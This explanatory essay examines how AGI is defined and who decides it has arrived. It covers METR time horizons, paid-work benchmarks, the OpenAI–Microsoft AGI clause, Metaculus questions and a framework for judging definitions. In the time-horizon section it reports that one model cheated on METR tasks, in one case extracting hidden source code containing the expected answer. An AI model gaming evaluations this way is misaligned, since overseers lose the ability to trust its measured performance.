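The cutoff date limits the system's experience, a control that outsiders don't have over commercial models. A system that had never read about curved spacetime could not repeat the theory from memory. The researchers would have to remove every later influence, including modern introductions to old books, and avoid steering the system towards an answer they already know. They would also have far less training text than today's models use, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data.

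The test's difficulty also depends on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had proposed that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need for general relativity. A cutoff in 1904, before special relativity, would make the test much harder. Researchers could make the test less dependent on one case by repeating it with other dates and discoveries.

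The test is still useful despite AI's recent successes in mathematics. Faisal reports that ARC Prize cited OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as evidence that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalised them. Both problems had been stated precisely long before any AI worked on them. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide what the problem was, and part of his achievement was to describe gravity as the geometry of space and time.

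A pass would therefore be excellent evidence that a system can form new concepts, although it could conceivably pass and still be poor at much else. A failure would be very weak evidence against AGI, because almost every physicist working in 1911 also failed to find the theory.

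## Can AGI be defined by the work a system can do?

Some definitions of AGI require only that a machine be able to do the work people do for a living, because almost no job involves inventing a theory of gravity. These definitions avoid the debate about which mental abilities matter, since an employer can judge a piece of work without knowing how the system produced it. But someone still has to decide which work counts, how good it must be, and how often the system may fail.

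### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is still in use. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted it when reporting the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Each part of it has a lenient reading and a strict one:

| Phrase | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
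|---|---|---|
| "highly autonomous" | Finishes an assigned task without help | Runs a project for months and decides what needs doing |
| "systems" | Several specialised systems, taken together | One system that does all of it |
| "outperform humans" | Does the work faster or more cheaply than a typical worker | Reliably does better work than an expert |
| "most economically valuable work" | Over half of the work people do at a computer | Over half of all paid work, including physical work |

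Autonomy is hard to judge. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. If autonomy means working without help, Astra was less autonomous, but a good web designer would have asked the same question. A better standard might be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent person.

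The plural "systems" matters because companies now run many models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the proof as well would be a mistake. On the lenient reading, which counts systems together, a thousand narrow programs could also meet the definition, though none of them would be general.

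"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but a hundred times cheaper might still take most of the professional's customers. Sarma and colleagues use a definition close to OpenAI's but require only work "at or above human level", so matching humans would be enough. METR requires expert-level work on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, including complex projects that last for months.

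Even the meaning of "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose desk jobs account for 45% of the hours people work in some country but 55% of the wages. A system that could do every desk job and nothing else could do most of the work measured by wages, but not by hours. Neither measure would include raising one's own children, which is difficult and valuable but unpaid.

### Employment and earnings tests

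In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test sets a lower standard of quality than OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to do better than humans. It is stricter about what a system must do, because it requires whole jobs and not just some of the tasks within them.

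In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system given $100,000 could make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system would have to find a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the marketing, with people stepping in only for formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman intended this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI.

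A bank balance is much easier to check than a list of mental abilities, but one success could be luck or a narrow talent for advertising, and most people would fail the test. The test also needs a human baseline. Huxiu reports that a shop in San Francisco run by an AI system lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. This suggests poor judgment, but plenty of new shops run by people lose money too. A fair comparison would give several human managers the same money and premises.

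### Defining the milestone by its effect on the economy

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition extends the approach from one business to the whole economy. As an example of a numerical criterion, METR gives world economic growth of 10% a year, a figure it takes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is roughly the recent average.

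Growth on that scale would be hard to miss, but it is a poor definition of AGI. If a company built a system that can do any job but kept it for internal use, growth would barely change. Or businesses might adopt the system quickly but have to wait for factories and power stations. Growth can also be fast without any AI, as China's was for decades. A profit threshold, such as the $100 billion in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, is even less connected to generality, because one very popular product could reach it.

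These criteria are more useful for their original purpose of describing consequences. A finance ministry planning for mass unemployment needs to know when the economy will change, and may not care whether one general system or many narrow ones are responsible.

### How surveys word the milestone

In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation.

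The date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that were better and cheaper at every task could also do every occupation. Researchers were told in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption, so slow deployment should not account for the gap. It seems more likely that they thought of abstract problems when they read "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

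According to Sarma and colleagues, changing how a question is framed can also move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before, and the median for full automation was 48 years earlier.

In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described this as the most recent large survey of experts. Its respondents answered before models could work on their own for hours, so their dates are now mainly of historical interest. The inconsistency between the two answers is still a good reason to ask what a forecaster had in mind before relying on any AGI forecast.

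### Benchmarks of paid work

Researchers have since built benchmarks from the kind of work people get paid for. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

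GDPval's headline score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%, and GPT-5.2 reached about 71% that December. Because ties count, a model can score above 50% even if it loses to the expert more often than it wins. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% would score 55%.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, gave a very different impression. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, which took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

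Models of the same generation therefore came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clear instructions, while a freelance project often requires many files that have to fit together. Both benchmarks use economically valuable work, so OpenAI's definition gives no reason to prefer either. The scores are several model generations old and are a poor guide to today's systems.

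Among newer results for other tests, AGI Society lists scores for Astra of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI groups with its computer-use tests. On OSWorld 2.0, another test in that group, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show rapid progress, but they don't compare Astra with people, so they can't establish that it outperforms anyone. GDPval does make that comparison, but OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out.

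In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from employees' work at the research group Epoch AI. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best on Epoch's index of general capability, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research group's work is a tiny part of the economy, but this evidence is among the most recent available and concerns the kind of desk work at which language models should be strongest.

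### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express a model's ability in units of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the model's running time. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

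METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

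The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which P equals 0.8.

Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. These are probably another model's figures. METR's page had no measurement of Astra at the start of September, just before the model's release, and the numbers closely resemble METR's for the much older Claude Opus 4.6. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in April.

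The two figures are still useful for showing how the curve works. Together they imply that k is about 0.59, which gives these horizons for other levels of reliability:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even so, whether a model passes clearly depends on the reliability required. If AGI were defined as the ability to complete a task that takes a person a working day, this model would pass at 50% reliability and fall far short at 80%.

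### How reliable does a worker have to be?

A 50% success rate can be very useful when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect, though it would be useless for running a payroll. If a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof, a user can run the model again after a failure. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

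Repeated attempts often help less than this calculation suggests. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed would probably not have helped, however many attempts it made. An employer who knew which tasks these were could give them to a person, but a single reliability figure doesn't show which they are.

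People also fail at tasks, so requiring a 99% success rate from a machine could be stricter than requiring it to outperform humans. METR's method mostly ignores human failures because it times only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

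The result can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs, which an employer would presumably not count as good work.

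### What happens on longer and messier tasks?

By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper put o3, a leading model of early 2025, at around 110 minutes. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so Astra's exact time horizon is uncertain, but progress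 would still have been extremely fast if the figure were off by a factor of two.

The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

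The bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply to other kinds of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. The November update added a few that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

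Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for employees' real work with estimates based on METR's chart. According to Faisal, Naam's real-work horizons at 80% reliability were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long.

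I would not treat those ratios as precise, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index, and employees may save their hardest problems for the AI. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a model that passed an 80% threshold on METR's tasks could fall well short of that threshold at work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

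### From tasks to jobs

A system that can do most of the tasks in a job cannot necessarily do the job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that all have to go right, and a system completes each with 80% reliability. If the failures are independent, it gets through all ten only 11% of the time. A person who checks each step could fix most of the mistakes, which might make the system very valuable, but the work would still require a person.

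Employees also know things that a test leaves out. METR's two-hour tasks are those that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's day. Many jobs involve persuading colleagues or dealing with customers, which nobody can score automatically. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would allow AI to automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

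One alternative is to wait and see whether employers replace people with AI. This tests whole jobs under real conditions, but adoption lags behind capability, and employment depends on many other things. Huxiu mentions a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Huxiu also reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both findings could be true if AI makes experienced workers more productive and does the tasks that companies used to give to beginners. Neither shows what AI could do if every employer used it well.

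### Does valuable work stay valuable?

Automation changes which work is economically valuable. In an economy that pays $100 for all its work, a machine might learn to do $60 of it. If competition then cuts the price of the automated work by 95%, that work is worth only $3. People still earn $40 for the rest, assuming their wages don't change. The machine does 60% of economically valuable work at the old prices, but only about 7% at the new ones.

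OpenAI's definition does not specify which prices to use when valuing work. At current prices, AGI could keep getting harder to reach as machines improve, because work that machines do cheaply stops counting for much of the total. Farming, for example, once employed most Americans and now employs fewer than 2%, largely because of machines, yet nobody would say that tractors do most of today's economically valuable work.

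One solution is to fix the list of work and its prices at a particular date, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the definition, so that forecasters can agree on a target that doesn't move. But a system could meet that standard while most people still had jobs, because they had moved into work that was rare or badly paid in 2018. It is less clear whether it would then seem natural to call the system an AGI, since the people it was supposed to outperform would be doing work it couldn't do.

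## Who decides that a milestone has been reached, and by what procedure?

Fixing a list of work and its prices would give OpenAI's definition a stable target, but somebody would still have to examine a system and decide whether it qualifies. That decision depends on who makes it, what criterion they apply, what evidence they accept, and what they stand to gain or lose.

Forecasts of AGI often say little about who will decide whether it has arrived, or how. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published that year's *State of AI Report*, which makes nine predictions for the next twelve months and ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction has no definition, so it is unclear how anyone will mark it. The report marks its own predictions a year later, and is fairly strict. It counted only two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct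 and three as wrong, because a prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as correct. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which states no conditions to check.

Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date was 2050. The 23-year gap between Benaich and the panel may reflect a disagreement about the future of AI or just different definitions of "AGI".

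### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' announcements and a press report.

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The announcement did not define AGI, and the only published definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, so OpenAI would presumably have had to show that its systems met it. According to press reports, OpenAI's own nonprofit board would make the decision. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from its main investor, so OpenAI stood to gain from its own ruling.

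In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement contained a very different criterion. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

This threshold makes commercial sense, but it is a strange definition of intelligence, because a system that could do every human job might never meet it if OpenAI gave the system away. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and the threshold meant that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those returns in full. The reported wording refers to the ability to make profits, not to profits already made, so OpenAI would have needed to forecast its sales, costs and competition to prove that its systems qualified. The wording also sets no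 time limit. A product that earned $10 billion a year would reach the total in ten years if no competitor undercut it.

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, including the right to host OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI would have to keep sharing revenue with it. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also secured a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut off its access completely.

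The panel made it much harder for OpenAI to declare AGI prematurely, but it didn't prevent a late declaration, because the announced procedure began only when OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built a qualifying system and chosen not to disclose it, perhaps to avoid regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The announcement also didn't name the panel's members or specify what evidence they would require.

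In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Because they had not published the definition, outsiders could not tell whether it still included the $100 billion threshold.

Two months later, the payments stopped depending on whether AGI had been reached. Under the terms announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. It keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively.

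| Version | Who would decide | What they would have to show | Who would gain from a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board, according to press reports | Probably that the systems met the charter's definition | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | That its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, once its early investors could expect their full return |
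| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | That the systems met an unpublished definition | OpenAI, through the end of exclusivity and revenue sharing |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as payments are concerned | Nothing | Neither company, at least under the published terms |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is more cautious, because the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role. The companies may simply have wanted predictable payments, so the change doesn't show that they had found AGI impossible to verify.

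### Metaculus's weaker question

A forecasting site, by contrast, publishes its resolution criteria years in advance, and its administrators don't gain or lose billions of dollars by applying them. But criteria written early can become outdated, as two questions from 2020 show.

The first, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can do four things, each of which should be easy for a typical college-educated person:

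- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a former annual chatbot contest.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. This tests whether a reader can work out, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It has to work from images of the pages and must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
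- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified" rather than four separate programs in one package. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game. The question requires one model rather than three, but this is a minor problem because a newer model could probably do everything the older ones did. The bigger problem is that at least two of the three results don't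 clearly satisfy the written conditions.

The Turing test is the most doubtful of the four conditions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest because it is the only adversarial one. The site's administrators also interpreted the condition as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, noting that judges in the old contest had asked chatbots Winograd questions. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, but its judges were undergraduates and paid participants who mostly made small talk. An informed judge might also identify a commercial model by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, even though refusing is not evidence about its intelligence.

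The SAT condition is the most outdated. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023, above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't inspect the data to check. The limit on exams in the training data was a reasonable way to separate ability from memory in 2020, but applied literally now, it could disqualify a system that solves research problems in mathematics.

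The Winograd condition is probably met, though later than Mollick's count implies. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande, the harder version that the question gives as an example, but later models have done much better.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was a good choice in 2020 because the game rarely rewards the player, which makes it very hard to learn by trial and error. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, and specialised programs that mastered the game needed far more. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can learn an unfamiliar game quickly, but those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time. A language model's training data may also include maps and walkthroughs of a game this old. The question limits practice on SAT exams but has no similar rule for the game, so a pass might be less impressive than the question's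 author intended.

The Metaculus median moved from 16 April 2027 in September 2025 to 23 June 2028 in June 2026, although AI had improved quickly in the meantime. In July 2026 it was earlier again, at 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029, and the question was still open. One likely reason the forecasts don't simply follow ability is that forecasters also have to predict when somebody will run these tests and when the administrators will accept the results, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their latest models on a game from 1984.

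### The stricter question

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months after the first. Its tasks only have to be achievable by some humans, which allows them to be much harder. There are again four conditions for a single unified system:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions.
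- It assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people, using suitable robotic equipment.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and scores at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

The MMLU and APPS conditions now mostly need documentation. Leading models have passed the 90% average on MMLU. The minimum for every subject is less reliable than it looks, because some of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked in 2024, so a system with perfect knowledge of virology could lose marks for correct answers. Today's models can write far more complicated programs than APPS requires, but companies have moved on to harder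 benchmarks and rarely publish an APPS score.

The other two are real obstacles. No published Turing test has combined two hours of conversation with images, audio and determined judges. A single pass would be enough if the site's administrators considered the test well designed, so the decision depends partly on their judgment. Building the model car requires a robot with good hands as well as a system that can follow instructions. A system could do all the desk work in the economy and still leave the question open because it could not build the car. Someone who thinks AGI should include physical skill will regard this as a strength, though one model car is a narrow test of that skill.

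In July 2026 the Metaculus median for this question was 8 November 2030, compared with April 2030 in February 2025. A copy of the question on Manifold, where people bet play money, is titled *When will the first general AI system be devised* and has had an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, so a few very late forecasts can make it much later than the median.

Even a system that met all four conditions might not persuade people that it is AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a prediction market on whether the first system to pass will be general enough to be called AGI. In April 2026 its users put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%, though the market was tiny, so the number means little. The market's creator will settle it by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which is the kind of judgment the four detailed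 conditions were supposed to replace.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used a longer list of tasks in a bet they made at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.
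2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
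7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.
10. Take any proof from the mathematical literature and translate it into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, $20,000 goes to a charity of Marcus's choice, while a loss for Marcus costs only $2,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be more than 91% confident of winning to justify the bet on financial grounds alone.

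The bet is still open, with about a year to run. AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage regarded success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and that Marcus cited the list in September 2026 when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived.

Some of the tasks look much closer to being achieved than they did in 2024. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence of progress on the fourth, though "almost any new video game" covers far more than small turn-based puzzles. Its work on formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, but the bet requires a system that can handle arbitrary proofs, not just one.

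Brundage can't win on seven tasks alone, and the other three require prize-level work, so AI must produce at least one outstanding book, screenplay or discovery. A discovery seems the most likely of the three. A solution to a famous problem in fluid mechanics is an obvious candidate, but Marcus could object that proving an existing conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm, and that there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The result of the bet may therefore depend on a dispute about what "Nobel-calibre" means.

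The list is also stricter than most people's idea of AGI, since hardly anyone can write a prize-winning novel. But it tests breadth better than either forecasting question, and the two people most likely to argue about the result have opposite interests in it. Kurzweil and Kapor also set up the committee that will settle their bet to include opposing interests.

### A framework for judging definitions

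These arrangements fail in different ways, and Aguilera Briones proposes a systematic way to compare them. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI) is used to assess whether someone else's definition of AGI could serve as a public standard that independent evaluators could use to settle whether a system qualifies. A definition that scores badly can still be useful for another purpose. For example, a safety trigger should probably tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict.

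The first part of the framework rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Operationalisability:** The definition supplies a test whose result other people can reproduce.
- **Generality:** It requires breadth across areas chosen before anyone sees the results, or success in conditions for which the system had no preparation.
- **Explicitness on autonomy:** It states whether the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, and only silence scores low.
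- **Reference standard:** It identifies the people or the fixed threshold that the system has to match.
- **Procedural stability:** The rule keeps its meaning over time, and its authors record any changes and don't apply them to results they already know.

Aguilera Briones rated one example from each of five families of definition, and deliberately did not add up the ratings:

| Definition | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
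|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's skill acquisition and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

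The first row is a composite of common claims, not one person's definition. Its ratings are low because claimants can choose the tasks and the people for comparison, even after seeing the results, which makes it easy to claim success. None of the five definitions earns a high rating for stability. ARC-AGI's stability rating is reduced because a score on one version can't be compared directly with a score on the next.

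Some of the ratings are debatable. The ten domains get a high rating for their test, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals, so "partial" seems more accurate under the framework's own rule. The domains' high rating for the reference standard is also generous, since most well-educated adults would fall short of full marks. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would agree. Until someone does, the criteria, used as a list of questions, are more useful than the ratings.

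### Auditing the contract

The second part of DAF-AGI is an audit that records who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones keeps these facts separate from the ratings so that readers don't overlook a bad arrangement for applying a technically good definition.

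The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft does poorly on most of them. Before October 2025, OpenAI had written the only published definition, stood to gain from a positive verdict and would make the initial determination. The expert panel improved the certification but did not change the companies' interests. The public still could not read the full agreement or appeal a decision, and the two companies could rewrite the rule whenever both agreed. They redesigned the arrangement twice in seven years.

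Aguilera Briones does not rate the contract on the five criteria, but they can be applied to its reported profit threshold. The threshold would rate partial for its test, because $100 billion is a definite number but the "ability" to earn it is open to argument. It would rate low for generality and autonomy, since it required neither breadth nor any particular degree of independence. The standard is fairly precise but would probably rate only partial because it has no time limit. Stability would also be partial at best, because the public had no record of changes to the rule. Compared with the charter, the threshold was easier to put in a contract but had much less to do with general intelligence.

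The audit also applies to the thresholds that AI companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision with advice from an internal safety group. Under the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it aims to have outside reviewers. Companies with a stake in the result set all of these thresholds, but some are much easier to check than others.

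Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad have even less influence. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6% of the world's output and receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. If one of them wrote a foreign company's definition of AGI into its laws, it could not renegotiate the definition as Microsoft did. Aguilera Briones proposes that governments have enough expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse later revisions. They would not each invent their own, which would make systems harder to compare. The proposal seems sensible, and it would cost far less than building a competitive AI industry. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest, because the proposal extends the author's wider research programme.

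### Interests outside a contract

Most declarations of AGI are made outside any formal procedure, so nobody has to disclose an interest. Investors may pay more for a company that has reached AGI, but regulators may also impose stricter rules on it. Aguilera Briones observes that the same company can benefit from announcing AGI to one audience and playing it down to another. Huang gains from excitement about AI systems because Nvidia sells the chips that most of them run on. Sceptics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus has a public reputation for doubting the technology and a bet to win, and benchmark designers want people to keep using their benchmarks.

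A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it. OpenAI's staff know more about Astra than anyone else does, and excluding everyone with an interest would also exclude most of the expertise. It is more sensible to require interested people to name their criterion before they see the results and to let someone else run the test. According to AGI Society, neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, specified a definition, a test or a threshold when they made their claims in September 2026. In early 2026, a formal declaration by OpenAI would still have gone to an expert panel before it affected Microsoft's rights. When Brockman gave his personal opinion in an interview that September, no published contract term required anyone to check it.

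## Has AGI already been reached?

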